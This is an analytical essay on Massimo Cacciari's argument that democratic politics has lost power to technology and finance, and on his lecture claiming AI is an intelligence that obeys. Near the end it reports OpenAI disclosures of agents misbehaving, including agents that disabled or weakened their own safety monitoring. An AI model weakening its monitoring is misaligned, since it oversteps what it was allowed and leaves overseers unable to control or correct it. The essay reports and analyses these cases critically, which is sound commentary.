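# Massimo Cacciari on artificial intelligence, big tech and the weakness of democratic politics

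## Who Cacciari is and where his argument comes from

Massimo Cacciari, born in Venice in 1944, is an Italian philosopher who has spent much of his life in elected office. His central political claim is that democratic governments have lost their decision-making power to a worldwide system of technology, industry and finance. He calls the linked forces in this system the technical-economic powers, and counts artificial intelligence and the companies that own it among them. He gave a lecture on AI in 2025, but his argument is older than the current AI boom. He developed it in two short books, one on the sociologist Max Weber and one on an obscure figure in a New Testament letter.

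Cacciari studied philosophy at Padua and wrote his thesis on Kant. According to Fondazione Bracco's short CV, *Massimo Cacciari*, he became full professor of aesthetics in 1985 and dean of philosophy at the San Raffaele university in Milan in 2002, and is now emeritus. His publisher's author page, Seagull Books' *Massimo Cacciari*, puts his critique of German idealism's dialectical tradition at the centre of his work. That tradition, which runs through Hegel, holds that opposed forces are reconciled in a higher unity. Cacciari's doubt about this extends to his politics, where he expects the conflict between government and economy to continue.

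Cacciari sat in the Italian parliament for the Communist Party from 1976 to 1983 and served on its industry commission. He was mayor of Venice from 1993 to 2000 and again from 2005 to 2010, and a member of the European Parliament from 1999 to 2000. Hernando (2021), in *Massimo Cacciari, Il lavoro dello spirito*, notes that he has stayed out of direct political work since 2010 and has founded schools to train politicians and administrators. According to Hernando, he most often develops his argument for a wider public on the television channel La7 and in the Turin newspaper *La Stampa*. He was a guest on La7's talk show *Otto e mezzo* in June 2026, according to Zazoom's *Cacciari a La7* (2026). Zazoom's *Cacciari* (2026), drawing on the local newspaper, reports that he opened a course on politics in Bergamo in November 2026 by warning of "enormous concentrations of financial and technological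 power" that exceed what single national governments can control.

Some reports of Cacciari's remarks call for caution. The news aggregator Zazoom reduces his appearance on the June broadcast to one remark about an unrelated quarrel, and its item on Bergamo contains only one quoted sentence and a reporter's summary. Texts that Cacciari did not write also seem to circulate under his name. The Italian site Gli Stati Generali ran a piece headlined "Il Cacciari che non c'era" ("The Cacciari who wasn't there"). According to the teaser on Zazoom, thousands of people shared a long, well-written text with his name and a pensive photograph on 5 and 6 November. The teaser doesn't include the year or the text's content, so the episode supports only the general rule that a striking quotation from Cacciari needs to be traced to a dated first publication. His books and full-length interviews are more reliable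 sources.

### Weber and the steel cage

Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, lectured to students in Munich on science as a vocation in 1917 and on politics as a vocation on 28 January 1919. At the time of the second lecture, Germany was passing from monarchy to republic and Munich was in revolutionary unrest. Cacciari edited an Italian edition of both lectures in 2006. He freely develops their themes in his own book, *Il lavoro dello spirito* ("The labour of spirit"), which is little more than a hundred pages long. Adelphi published it in 2020 for the centenary of Weber's death, and an English translation by Matteo Mandarini followed in October 2025 (genialokal, *The Labour of Spirit*).

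The title translates the German phrase *geistige Arbeit*, which means intellectual and creative work, the kind that people direct themselves instead of carrying out on command. "Spirit" has no religious sense here. According to the book description at Libreria Coletti, German thinkers from Kant and Goethe through to Marx took such work as the model of what all work could become, and political authority drew its legitimacy from that promise of liberation. Cacciari reads Weber's two lectures as one argument about two forms of this work. In an interview with Bellusci (2019), in *L'ultimo eroe*, he said that science and politics have to function together but remain distinct, each with its own logic.

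Hernando explains in his account of the book that modern science had a technical and productive side from the start, and that researchers cannot get far without a lot of money, so their work has to find a place in the productive system. Cacciari develops the point in *Intervista a Massimo Cacciari* (2021), a conversation with the labour-law scholar Adalberto Perulli. He drops Marx's idea that hours of labour measure wealth but keeps what he regards as the core, that capitalism depends on appropriating the productivity of living labour. Today that labour is above all scientific, and it draws on a whole society's schooling and culture.

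Such a system can advance without ends of its own. Scientists who keep to the standards of their discipline can establish which means produce which result, but they have to give up ruling on ultimate values because, as the philosopher Esposito (2020) puts it in his review, science has no competence there. Firms judge the result by whether it pays, and each success becomes the starting point for the next round. Chemists can work out how to make a battery hold more charge, and buyers will settle whether it sells, but neither has to ask what the extra power is for. Growth continues without anyone having the task of setting a purpose for the whole, even though everyone involved may have clear purposes.

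Weber's image for this condition is the "steel cage" (often "iron cage" in English), an organisation that people built for their own purposes and that now sets the terms on which they live. In Esposito's summary, the cage puts politics under the control of economics and technology. Hernando describes the same system with Martin Heidegger's term *Gestell*, which refers to the way modern technology makes everything appear as a resource waiting to be used. This book draws mainly on Weber and Marx, however.

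Cacciari asks whether the cage also closes on politics, and he approaches the question through the idea of contract. A contract binds the parties to what they agreed, whether or not the agreement is just or benefits anyone else. If politics is reduced to contract, the state still uses its courts and police to enforce agreements, but the community no longer sets ends through the state. Cacciari calls the capacity to set ends and give binding order to other powers the Political (*il Politico*). The book expresses the fear of this reduction when it describes the rule-of-law state as the one that places "the pure form of contract" above itself.

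Adalberto Perulli quoted that sentence back to him and objected to it on legal grounds. Even for Hans Kelsen, who theorised law as a hierarchy of norms, a contract has force only because the state recognises it, under higher rules that limit its form and content. Perulli added that businesses don't treat agreements as sacred, since the economic analysis of law approves of breaking a contract when the breach is efficient. Cacciari largely concedes the point. In Perulli and Cacciari, he calls his treatment of *nomos*, the Greek word for law or order, too "abbreviated" and says Perulli was right to point out its contradictions. He then restates the claim as one about conduct, saying that the decisive actors in global finance and industry increasingly regulate themselves and press states to "accompany" the process on tax, trade and labour without resisting it.

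The restated version is better. It concerns who has the stronger bargaining position, so it could be true even if every contract depended on a state's courts. But it needs evidence, and in the interview Cacciari offers none beyond saying that the general tendency seems to him beyond doubt.

Cacciari does not think contract can replace political authority either. *M. Cacciari, Il lavoro dello spirito* (Piazzese, 2021) quotes a passage from the book in which he argues that no invisible hand brings science, technology and masses of dependent workers into harmony, and that without political authority the contradictions between them would stall capitalism itself. He writes there that the Political may even be capitalism's future, though only in the form of empire and of conflict between imperial spaces. He also told Adalberto Perulli that growing inequality produces conflicts inside each state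 that the logic of contract cannot settle, and that his whole essay "reacts" against giving up. If the technical-economic powers need an authority they cannot supply themselves, governments have something to bargain with, and their loss of power cannot be complete.

### The power that restrains

The earlier book, *Il potere che frena* ("The power that restrains"; Adelphi, 2013), approaches the same problem through theology. It appeared in English as *The withholding power* (Cacciari and Caygill, 2018). Its subject is the *katechon*, a Greek word for that which holds back. In the second letter to the Thessalonians, which tradition attributes to Paul, something or someone is holding off the Antichrist, the last enemy of Christ. This restrainer must be gone before the Antichrist can appear and Christ can return to defeat him. The letter does not identify the restrainer, and theologians have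 argued about who or what it is since the first centuries of the Church.

By delaying the final disaster, the katechon also delays the salvation that comes after it. Gentili (2016), in *L'agonia del potere*, cites Esposito's objection that, to protect people from evil, the katechon keeps the ultimate good from showing itself. Frey, in *Restrain*, finds the same ambivalence in the idea of worldly government, which on this reading lasts only by postponing any verdict on its worth.

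Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933, turned the katechon into a political concept. He wrote in 1947 that one must be able to name a katechon for every epoch since Christ, because the role had never been vacant. His model was the medieval Christian empire, an authority set over other powers and rooted in a territory. Gentili explains that territory matters so much to Schmitt because only an order rooted in land can restrain powers that have no land of their own and so cross every border and escape every jurisdiction. A critic of global finance would find this argument useful, whatever he thinks of Schmitt.

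Maremagnum's description of *Il potere che frena* calls Cacciari's relation to Schmitt one of "divergent agreement". He accepts that Western political ideas carry a buried theological inheritance, but is less willing to treat restraint as the whole job of political power. The description contrasts empire with a power that only contains, administers and distributes, and leaves open whether some mixture of the two is needed. Genealogies of Modernity's *Holding Open the Present* likewise counts his study among those that find the katechon a curiously reductive tool for understanding sovereign power. This worry fits his later book on Weber, since a government that only restrains has given up proposing ends, and the technical-economic system supplies none.

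The claim that matters most for his later remarks on technology is that technical powers, once they have broken loose, tolerate no nomos above them and no Political that could put them back in order. This wording comes from the reviewer Paolo Perulli, who recalls *Il potere che frena* (2013) in *Cacciari ed Esposito dentro il Kaos* (2026), his discussion of the book *Kaos* that Cacciari published with Esposito in 2026. Gentili gives the paraphrase some support, citing nine pages of the 2013 book for the idea that lawlessness has become a new order that governs itself.

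Together, the two readings make the claim more precise. Banks and technology firms follow many rules, including technical standards, contracts and statutes, but on Cacciari's account no rule ranks above the technical-economic powers and assigns them their place. This also makes the katechon harder to imagine today. People call for a restrainer when they see things falling apart, and a self-governing order that delivers goods and services on time gives them little reason to. Still, the phrase "tolerate no nomos" is absolute. Cacciari himself said in 2021 that global actors regulate themselves *more and more*, a claim of degree that is much easier to defend.

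Gentili has a more basic objection to using the katechon as a guide to politics. He argues that anyone who reasons this way ends up with an opponent that looks wholly unpolitical, such as the market or the technocrats in Brussels, and can then picture politics only as a territorial state or a bigger version of one. He thinks markets already govern, through debt and insecure work, and that any alternative has to start there. The objection applies fully to Schmitt but only partly to Cacciari, who describes a "political capitalism" in which politics and the market have already mixed, and who asks in his Weber book whether a Political beyond the state has become necessary.

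### A structural weakness

Esposito calls the two books an indispensable diptych and advises reading the last pages of the second together with the first. In those pages, Cacciari disputes the cause and effect in a common complaint about politicians, which is that public life is in a bad way because they are corrupt or incompetent, and that the remedy is to replace them. He does agree that they are incompetent. In a passage that Piazzese quotes, he describes an "incompetent multitude" pouring onto the political stage and varnishing vague passions and resentments with political identity.

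His thesis, which Hernando quotes from the book, is that the more the effective power of politics shrinks, the more its demagogic side "necessarily" grows. Parties, unions and associations, which once stood between citizens and government, lose strength. The recognition that a society contains many conflicting interests fades with them, and the myth of a single "people" takes over. Leaders who can decide little then have a strong incentive to compete by appealing directly to that people. Esposito applies this to nationalists who promise to take back control, arguing that their "sovereignism" masks economic globalism. On this view, voters who throw out one set of incompetents will send the next set into offices with the same limits.

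Able people are still necessary, but they cannot do much alone. Cacciari told Bellusci in 2019 that politics had become a "mere attribute" of the economy. He ruled out a nostalgic return to "politics in command" and asked for politicians able to contradict economic power, backed by adequate technical and organisational structures. He admitted that things were so far from this that the idea felt like an abstract utopia. In 2013 l'Unità had reported him calling for an autonomous Political with roots in mass organisations.

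The weak point in Cacciari's argument is the word "necessarily". Piazzese asks whether politics is in crisis at all if it is the only kind that fits contemporary capitalism. On that view nothing has broken down, and only another model of development would change the outcome. Governments also signed the trade treaties and allowed the free movement of capital that now limit them, so some of their weakness may result from bad decisions as well as produce bad politicians. If Cacciari is right, capable and incapable governments of similar size should face much the same limits on tax, trade and labour law. If the capable ones have far more room to act, the ordinary complaint about politicians explains more than he allows.

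## How politics loses power to technology and finance

Cacciari summarised his thesis in a lecture for the association Noesis in Bergamo on 10 November 2026. L'Eco di Bergamo's *Cacciari e il significato dell’etica nella politica* (2026) had announced the evening as a chance to rediscover the foundations of democracy. The newspaper headlined its report of 12 November with his remark that the politician pursues what does not yet exist. His warning in the lecture is more careful than those in his books. He said that concentrations of financial and technological power "are asserting themselves", which describes a process still under way, and he spoke of *single* national governments, which leaves open whether several together could do what one cannot.

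The excerpt on Zazoom adds a passage on Machiavelli, who wanted rulers to learn from the centaur Chiron how to use both the beast and the man. The reporter glosses this as advice to combine the drive to create something new with a realistic view of present constraints. Cacciari's articles and talks since 2019 describe those constraints, and together they make up an argument in four steps:

1. A small number of companies and investors hold great technical and financial power and use it worldwide.
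2. No national government can control that power alone.
3. Governments come to depend on it.
4. Voters see that politics is powerless and turn to strong leaders.

Each step in this argument needs its own evidence. Dependence is separate from lack of control, since a government depends on an army it controls and doesn't depend on hurricanes, which it can't control. The size of technology companies therefore proves little about whether governments depend on them. Support for a strong leader doesn't prove that politics is powerless either, because voters might wrongly believe that it is.

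### One system and two great powers

Cacciari speaks of technology and finance together because he thinks they belong to one process. In the business daily *Il Sole 24 Ore* on 3 February, Cacciari (2019) called Western philosophy, science and technology a single system that has globalised the world. He asked where its rationality was, given that two world wars had broken out inside it. VareseNews (2021) reported that he said in a lecture on 22 February that technical and scientific progress had entered production processes and become capitalism.

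*Kaos*, his 2026 book with Esposito, applies this picture to the rivalry between the United States and China. In his review of 17 June 2026, Paolo Perulli explains that the Greek title means a void, left by the collapse of American dominance and of a shared international legal order. "Great spaces", Carl Schmitt's term for blocs larger than a nation state and led by one power, now confront each other. Mainly technical forces drive these blocs, and states struggle to keep up with these forces. The United States leaves them unregulated and China tries to control them, but both states depend on them.

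That last sentence is Perulli's paraphrase. He gives page numbers for several other points in the book but none for this one, so it is weaker evidence of Cacciari's view than a quotation would be. The claim also has a logical problem. If states depend on technology whether or not they regulate it, the claim needs some other kind of state that would count as independent, and Perulli does not describe one.

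China is the harder case for the thesis. Perulli notes that the book leaves China out, though he doesn't blame the two philosophers for it. He describes a country where people have work and can accumulate property but have no political rights, and where the state acts as an impartial third party as long as nobody questions its dominance. A state with that much authority over owners of capital still has the power to decide, at least at home.

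Perulli also takes from the book two opposite ideas about where the rivalry may lead. The worldwide technical, economic and financial system may restrain the two powers, because its interest is for everyone to go on together. Or its interest may lie in a "great catastrophe" that frees it from the old politics. Perulli uses the investor Peter Thiel to illustrate the second outcome, though he notes that the book doesn't mention him. Both ideas treat the system as if it had one interest. But companies that sell to both countries want calm, while arms makers may profit from tension, and the theory gives no way to tell whose interest would win.

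In his own writing, Cacciari leaves more power to political leaders. In *La Stampa* on 9 September, Cacciari (2024) argued that any attempt by one great space to gain hegemony over another can lead only to "global horror", so governments must negotiate and keep negotiating. This advice makes sense only if governments can still choose between war and peace. When l'Unità asked him in 2013 whether populism, the global economy and fundamentalism had doomed politics, he similarly answered that politics was still central and could not be given up.

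### What governments depend on

Two of Cacciari's columns from November 2021 give the best account of how a government can keep its offices and lose its purpose. Italy's prime minister was then Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank who led a coalition of almost all the main parties. In *L'incompetenza dei tecnocrati* (*La Stampa*, 3 November), Cacciari (2021) observed that Draghi, the premier world leaders admired most, said he would not dream of going into politics. His authority seemed to grow the less political he was.

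Cacciari called a pure technocracy about as likely as the birth of a winged horse. Each science is specialised, he argued, and a virologist is not a statistician. No discipline, nor all of them combined, can decide how the parts of a crisis fit together, which to tackle first or what the whole effort is for. He could easily imagine, however, a centralised government that made laws only to make the economic system as efficient as possible and remove whatever slowed it down. He asked whether China's "political capitalism" was already an example.

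The same column gives a reason why national governments fall behind. The order that followed the Second World War has collapsed and no new pact has replaced it, while climate, energy, migration and inequality form one connected crisis. Governments respond country by country, at speeds that seem impossible to harmonise. Cacciari writes that the great economic and financial powers "dominate, but do not order", because they cannot supply a new law for the world either. This coordination problem would exist even if no company were large, since two hundred governments would still find it hard to agree on issues such as emissions.

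Cacciari (2021), in *Emergenza perenne*, his *L'Espresso* column of 21 November, traces this process in Italy through the national plan for spending European recovery money after the pandemic. The government builds up its own staff of experts to carry out the plan, and decisions move to the executive. Parliament is reduced to examining decrees, while parties and unions add comments. He calls the commitments that Italy signed only the tip of the iceberg, because every state must also accept further limits to keep the protection of Europe's financial authorities.

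A heavily indebted state depends on lenders, who worry less when European institutions stand behind its debt, and those institutions set conditions. Yet Cacciari insists in the same column that the plan does not determine who will bear the cost of inflation or where to cut spending. Those are political decisions first and technical ones only later. They create losers, and parties that govern together in a permanent emergency prefer to avoid open conflict. By this account, politicians still have some of the power they seem to have lost, but decline to use it.

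He made the same double argument five years later. Dagospia's *La sinistra non ha il coraggio di dire niente sul fisco* (2026), which carries a report by the news agency ANSA, reports him as saying that Italy cannot borrow more with a public debt above three trillion euros and must find the money elsewhere, through a wealth tax or by some other means. He complained that the left lacks the courage to propose steeply progressive taxes because it fears losing votes. This implies that a government could raise these taxes and that the obstacle is the voters. Cacciari needs to say whether he believes this or thinks capital would leave the country first, in which case courage would not help much.

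Neither of the 2021 columns mentions a technology company. Together with the remarks on tax, they support a claim about public finance in a country with high debt and no currency of its own. That claim is plausible, but it doesn't automatically apply to AI companies, which do not lend to the Italian state or set conditions for its budget.

### The Turin dialogue and the turn to strong leaders

Cacciari discussed technology, finance and voters together in a public dialogue with the philosopher Maurizio Ferraris on 27 March 2025, at the Circolo dei lettori in Turin, as part of the Biennale Democrazia festival. Martinetti (2025) reported on it for *La Stampa* the next day. His article opens with Elon Musk in the Oval Office, wearing a cap, with his son on his shoulders, slighting the president of the United States. Martinetti presents the scene as the emblem of an economic caste that has seized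 technology. The image and the phrase are Martinetti's, and Cacciari does not mention Musk in any of the article's quotations. Ferraris mentioned him, in a remark about fear as a tool of government.

Cacciari called Trump "only the culminating point of a long trend", a crisis of democratic systems that cannot keep up with the technological revolution and with financial power. He saw Trump as the expression of a country in great difficulty, divided into a hundred thousand sects, and refused to treat him as folklore. In his view, Trump's tariffs defend the country against Chinese competition, and protectionism is always a symptom of weakness.

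Tariffs don't clearly show that politics is weak. A president who can raise the price of imports for a whole economy is using a great deal of state power, and many multinational companies would rather he didn't. Cacciari could answer that a confident country would not need tariffs. But that would make America weak compared with China, another state, and would not show politics losing power to technology and finance.

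Cacciari was more precise about Europe. He said the politicians who created the euro were trying to overcome obstacles and expected the currency to speed up political union. In his view, the European Union then admitted new members indiscriminately, including countries with nationalist governments, which made political union hard to imagine. He blamed a very weak political elite, weaker than that of the 1980s and 1990s and dependent on economic and financial mechanisms. Europe therefore has a common currency without a common government, and each state faces the markets with fewer tools than before. Because politicians took all these steps, his account of Europe gives more weight to the quality of leaders than his book on Weber does.

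Cacciari warned that unless people face reality, the powerlessness of politics will become more and more explicit, and most citizens will think that the solution is China or Putin. Cacciari (2024) had written in *La Stampa* on 14 October that political bodies that cannot renew themselves see an obscure danger everywhere, even in a demonstration, and resort to security laws and harsher sentences. Such harshness is consistent with his thesis, since a government can be hard on protesters and still powerless against bond markets. He made the same general complaint on television on 7 November 2026, speaking, according to L'Opinionista, of an economic, social and cultural crisis that nobody really tackles.

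Ferraris explained the same votes differently to the Turin audience. He said that people who choose Trump or Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, are not stupid, but are looking for answers that the left has failed to give because it protected the rights of a few and neglected the progress of the many. If he is right, a better opposition could win these voters back without any change in the power of states, whereas Cacciari's account implies that it would win office and then disappoint them too. Comparing countries could help decide between these explanations, since on Cacciari's account strong leaders should win the least support where governments visibly get things done, but neither philosopher offered such a comparison.

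### The 2020 column and its critic

An earlier dispute raises the question of whether nationalists cause the weakness of democracy or result from it. On 28 June 2020, during the pandemic, Cacciari published the column "La democrazia in crisi da distanza" (roughly, "Democracy in a crisis of distance") in *L'Espresso*. He described an age in which people find every border in space intolerable and claim to have abolished distance. He wrote that closeness disappears along with distance, and that nobody is lonelier than the person who believes he communicates perfectly because physical closeness has gone.

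These quotations come from *Ancora un Cacciari* (De Benedetti, 2020), published in the periodical *Il Covile* on 2 July. De Benedetti found Cacciari's reasoning tangled and asked whether distance or closeness had vanished. In his own account, the global market first pushes everyone together, because goods and money have to circulate without delay, and this forced closeness produces the loneliness that Cacciari describes. He argued that Cacciari worries about the small nationalist state but is silent about the "hyper-sovereignty" of the globalised world. He also argued that Cacciari treats the people who resist or lag behind as the source of the trouble, when they are reacting to their own powerlessness.

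The charge of silence is unfair to Cacciari's work as a whole, since his book on Weber, published the same year, is about the power of that world system. But the point about cause and effect is a good one, because anyone who thinks that states have already lost their power cannot also hold nationalists chiefly responsible for the loss. In Turin five years later, Cacciari avoided this difficulty by calling Trump the culmination of a trend, which makes the strong leader a product of the crisis.

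De Benedetti overstates his case when he says that the abolition of distance is "absolutely and definitively" complete. Only months earlier, governments had closed borders, shops and factories to slow the virus, at enormous cost to business. The closures also complicate Cacciari's argument, because they show that states could still stop much of economic life when they judged it necessary, although they did so for a limited time and then borrowed heavily to pay for it.

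### Tests from 2026

Recent conflicts between governments and AI companies allow a more direct check. None of the cases that follow are Cacciari's own examples.

The concentration of power is easy to confirm. According to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026), Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have together made more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to thirty years, along with some unrelated items. Construction has also pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in. This fits how Cacciari treats technology and finance as linked. But the phrase "no national government" is too broad, because all five companies have their headquarters in the United States and Washington has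 a great deal of power over them, even if Italy may have little.

These companies also have access to political leaders. According to Il Foglio's *Imperi digitali* (2026), about 70 per cent of the business delegation with the US president came from the digital or technology economy, and about 30 per cent from traditional industry, classic finance or manufacturing. Joining a delegation gives executives a chance to persuade politicians, but these figures don't show which side influenced the other.

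The lack of a federal law on the most advanced AI is better evidence for Cacciari's thesis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) described three major proposals in Congress that would set up a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. None is law. But a legislature may fail to act because companies are too strong, because its members disagree, or because most of them don't want the rule. Only the first reason supports the thesis, and the absence of a law doesn't show which reason applies.

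The Pentagon's treatment of the AI developer Anthropic suggests that governments can still exert power over technology companies. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation. The government thus punished a leading AI company for trying to set terms, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. But the argument that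 won on appeal was about the government's dependence on Anthropic, since a supplier that can alter its product keeps some power over the buyer.

Other public bodies have acted too. CBS News (October 2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. An investigation may end without any order, so it is weaker than a binding rule. Some US states already have binding rules. From 1 January 2027, New York will require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* in The Paypers (November 2026). A similar law has been in force in California since January 2026. These laws require companies to disclose what they do but leave them largely free to decide what to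 build. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue at which the law begins to apply.

InOltre's *Elon Musk e i limiti del potere economico sul consenso elettorale* (2026) treats the November vote in Texas as proof that money, digital platforms and visibility are not enough to win voters' support. This would refute the claim that billionaires can buy elections, but it hardly affects Cacciari's complaint that the winners can do so little once elected.

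Whether these cases confirm or refute Cacciari depends on what he means by "dependence", a word he uses loosely. In the weaker sense, governments need what the companies provide. This is true of the American government and probably of the Chinese, but rulers have always needed bankers and arms makers, and the companies also need courts and electricity grids. In the stronger sense, governments give way whenever the companies object. The Anthropic case contradicts this for a single company, but doesn't show what would happen if all the leading developers refused together.

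The meaning closest to his 2021 column is that governments no longer pursue any end except the efficiency of the economic system. To refute this, a government would have to accept slower technical or economic growth for the sake of something else and keep to that choice when the drawbacks appeared. The SAFE AI Act, one of the bills Transformer describes, would let the US government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, but it is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. If Congress passed it and a regulator enforced such a limit against the companies' wishes, Cacciari's claim would be wrong about the country where he thinks these powers are most free.

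## AI as an intelligence that obeys

Cacciari's lecture on AI is about the kind of intelligence that AI companies are trying to build and its effect on everyone who works. These companies can also gain a hold over governments by being rich and hard to replace, as a bank or an oil firm can, but that is not the lecture's subject. *Astrid Rassegna*, the journal of an Italian public-policy foundation, published the lecture in issue 10/2025. The text reads like the transcript of a talk and gives no date or place.

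Cacciari (2025) opens *Lezione sull'intelligenza artificiale* by saying that he is not a specialist. He leaves to others the technical and economic side of AI and the conflicts it may cause between the great political spaces. His subject is how the natural and the artificial are related. This limits what the lecture can prove, because it ends with a forecast about work that only economic evidence can settle.

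### Human beings as the object of technology

Cacciari begins with Aristotle, who held that human beings desire by nature to know. Everything they build therefore has a natural root, and he has little patience with people who present this as a discovery. Other animals also adapt to their surroundings, and a few primates make something like tools, but he says they follow tactics while people work out strategies. People first decide on a project, then calculate the means, and make the means if none exist. This procedure has no built-in limit. The chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* already describes man as a wonderful and terrible creature who finds a remedy for everything except death. Cacciari therefore considers limitless technology much older than the modern "Faustian" kind that the historian Oswald Spengler described.

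Cacciari sees a break with earlier technology, which people applied to the world outside them. Now they can also alter their own biological structure and the traits their descendants inherit, which makes them the object of technology as well as its subject. Earlier inventors were guided by a philosophy, shared by thinkers such as Francis Bacon and Leibniz, that technology would create a useful world. He finds no equivalent idea for a technology that can redesign its user. He thinks so many people feel disoriented because technical power has developed faster than culture, in the anthropological sense of a people's whole way of life.

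He is right that changing human heredity by design is new, but the rest of his claim is too strong. Vaccines, contraceptives and the factory clock acted on human bodies or habits, and people often decided what they thought of an invention only once they were living with it. Demichelis (2025), in *Carlo Galli e il controllo della tecnica*, recalls the motto of the 1933 world's fair in Chicago, that science discovers, industry applies and man conforms, and lists the assembly line and the atomic bomb among the things people have since adapted to.

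AI also fits awkwardly under this heading, because it changes nobody's biology. Cacciari includes it because, he argues, the mind now knows itself well enough to create another mind. He more or less contradicts this a few minutes later by saying that nobody knows what natural intelligence is.

### The argument about freedom

If we can't define our own intelligence, we can't easily set AI apart by naming an ability it lacks. We can't use calculation as the dividing line, because human thinking was never only calculation. Even Descartes, whom textbooks blame for separating reason from feeling, counted sensation as part of thought. People can tell at a glance that an anthill is natural and a house is designed, though a visitor from another planet might struggle. Cacciari expects this intuition to fail soon with machines that talk.

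Cacciari presents the point as a debate between the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Gödel argues that conversation will soon expose the machine, because it has a finite number of states and the mind does not. Turing answers that machines will learn by watching us, pick up our feelings and respond to them. The debate is largely a dramatisation, as Gödel's note criticising Turing on this point dates from 1972, 18 years after Turing died. Cacciari sides with Turing and says that machines may learn our anxieties and perhaps learn to dream.

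He therefore looks for the difference in self-knowledge, and argues as follows:

1. Intelligence is always directed at something. In consciousness it turns back on itself and asks "who are you?"
2. Consciousness in the full sense is knowledge of one's own singularity (*singolarità*), the irreducible uniqueness of this one individual. The word has nothing to do with the "technological singularity", a predicted runaway growth of machine intelligence.
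3. Freedom rests on that knowledge. I am free because I am myself and nobody else, and my relations with other people make me more aware of it.
4. An AI may become conscious in some sense, but it could only know itself as an artefact, with definite causes and known makers.
5. An AI therefore cannot be free, however far it develops on its own.

Cacciari anticipates the objection that human beings have causes too. He replies that the chain of conditions and accidents behind each person is too complex for anyone ever to determine, whereas an AI is an entirely determinate product. He calls this difference logically insurmountable and likens it to the principle of non-contradiction.

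The argument doesn't justify that much certainty. Developers choose a model's design, its training data and the objective it learns to meet. An automated process then adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and the developers cannot fully explain why it gives one answer rather than another. The training data contain the writing of millions of people, each with the tangled history that Cacciari describes. He quotes a saying that if one cell of his body told its life story, it would tell the life of the cosmos. Tracing all the causes of a single chatbot sentence would lead nearly as far back. If people and machines differ only in how well we can trace their causes, they differ in degree.

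Cacciari could instead appeal to purpose. A model exists because somebody wanted to use it, and parents don't design a child that way. This would be a difference in kind, but it conflicts with his own account of the break, which groups the people who modify DNA with the developers of AI as the "great creatives" of this century. If doctors edit an embryo's genes, the person who grows from it will have known makers for some traits. Unless that person is less free than everyone else, which few would accept, having a maker doesn't rule out freedom.

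Cacciari also doesn't explain why an artefact can't be singular. A potter can make a bowl unlike any other, and if the bowl were conscious, it could know both that it was made and that it was unique. Copying would give him a better argument, though he doesn't use it. A company can run thousands of copies of one model, stop them all and restart them from the same state, so it is hard to say which individual an AI's self-knowledge would be about. This argument would apply only as long as companies ran their systems this way.

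Cacciari also concedes more than his argument allows when he says that machines may learn our "being for death". The phrase comes from Heidegger, for whom facing a death that nobody else can undergo in my place singles me out as an individual. A machine that really learned this would have the singularity that Cacciari denies it. Perhaps he means only that machines will learn to talk as if they faced death. Corchia (2026) limits AI to such imitation in *La trappola dell’intelligenza artificiale tra mimesi imitativa e ideologia*, arguing that it reproduces human thought and behaviour in a reduced form without reaching self-consciousness or intention. His position is more consistent than Cacciari's because he doesn't grant the machine a consciousness that he then has to limit. But he still needs an account of what self-consciousness requires, and no such account is generally accepted.

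Cacciari has not shown that an AI could never be free, but he makes a much stronger case that nobody is trying to build a free one.

### Who would pay for a free machine?

Cacciari asks who would spend billions of dollars to produce an intelligence that is free in the human sense. He answers that the great economic and technical organisations want the opposite, an intelligence at their disposal. It must lack what Hegel called the power of negation, which here means the ability to say no. Machines break free in novels, but they are then no longer artificial intelligence in his sense.

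Developers train commercial chatbots to refuse many requests, so a chatbot that turns down a user is following the company's instructions. These refusals are therefore consistent with Cacciari's description of AI as an intelligence that obeys. They also sharpen his question about power, because they show that the company's instructions take priority over the user's.

Obedience matters politically because people in power have always needed other people. A government that wants to spy on its citizens needs thousands of officials, some of whom may leak documents, resign or work slowly. A factory owner needs workers, who can strike. If software does those jobs and can't refuse, the people in command need much less consent. Cacciari doesn't make this argument explicitly, but he says that AI is powerful because it is perfectly at someone's disposal, and that its influence is political as well as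 cultural. Corchia argues more directly that AI serves the economic and political interests of global corporations and helps establish new forms of social control.

An obedient intelligence would strengthen Cacciari's thesis that politics is weak, but it is a problem for his view, in Perulli and Cacciari, that capitalism depends on scientific labour. Workers on whom the system depends have a strong bargaining position, at least in principle. If AI can do the scientific work as well, they lose that position, and Cacciari would have to give up what he kept of Marx.

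Companies may want an obedient machine but fail to build one. Cacciari's claim that artificial intelligences cannot disobey or rebel except in science fiction is wrong about the products now in use. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

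An AI can misbehave without refusing, though. In *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, ABC News (October 2026) reported two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. If over-persistence was the cause, the cases fit rather well with another of Cacciari's ideas, "efficient doing" (*fare efficiente*), which is activity whose only aim is success in a fixed task. On this reading, the agents had too little of the power of negation to stop and ask whether anybody really wanted the monitoring weakened, as a human employee with the same instructions might have done.

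Late in the lecture Cacciari suggests another definition of freedom, as unpredictability. By that definition an agent that surprises its developers would already be a little free, so he needs to keep to the definition based on singularity.

The incidents also give reason to revise his political conclusion, because he assumes that whoever owns an artificial intelligence commands it. The companies do gain power over workers, customers and perhaps governments, but they have less control over their own systems than he supposes. People who never chose to use those systems may suffer when that control fails.

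### The crossroads

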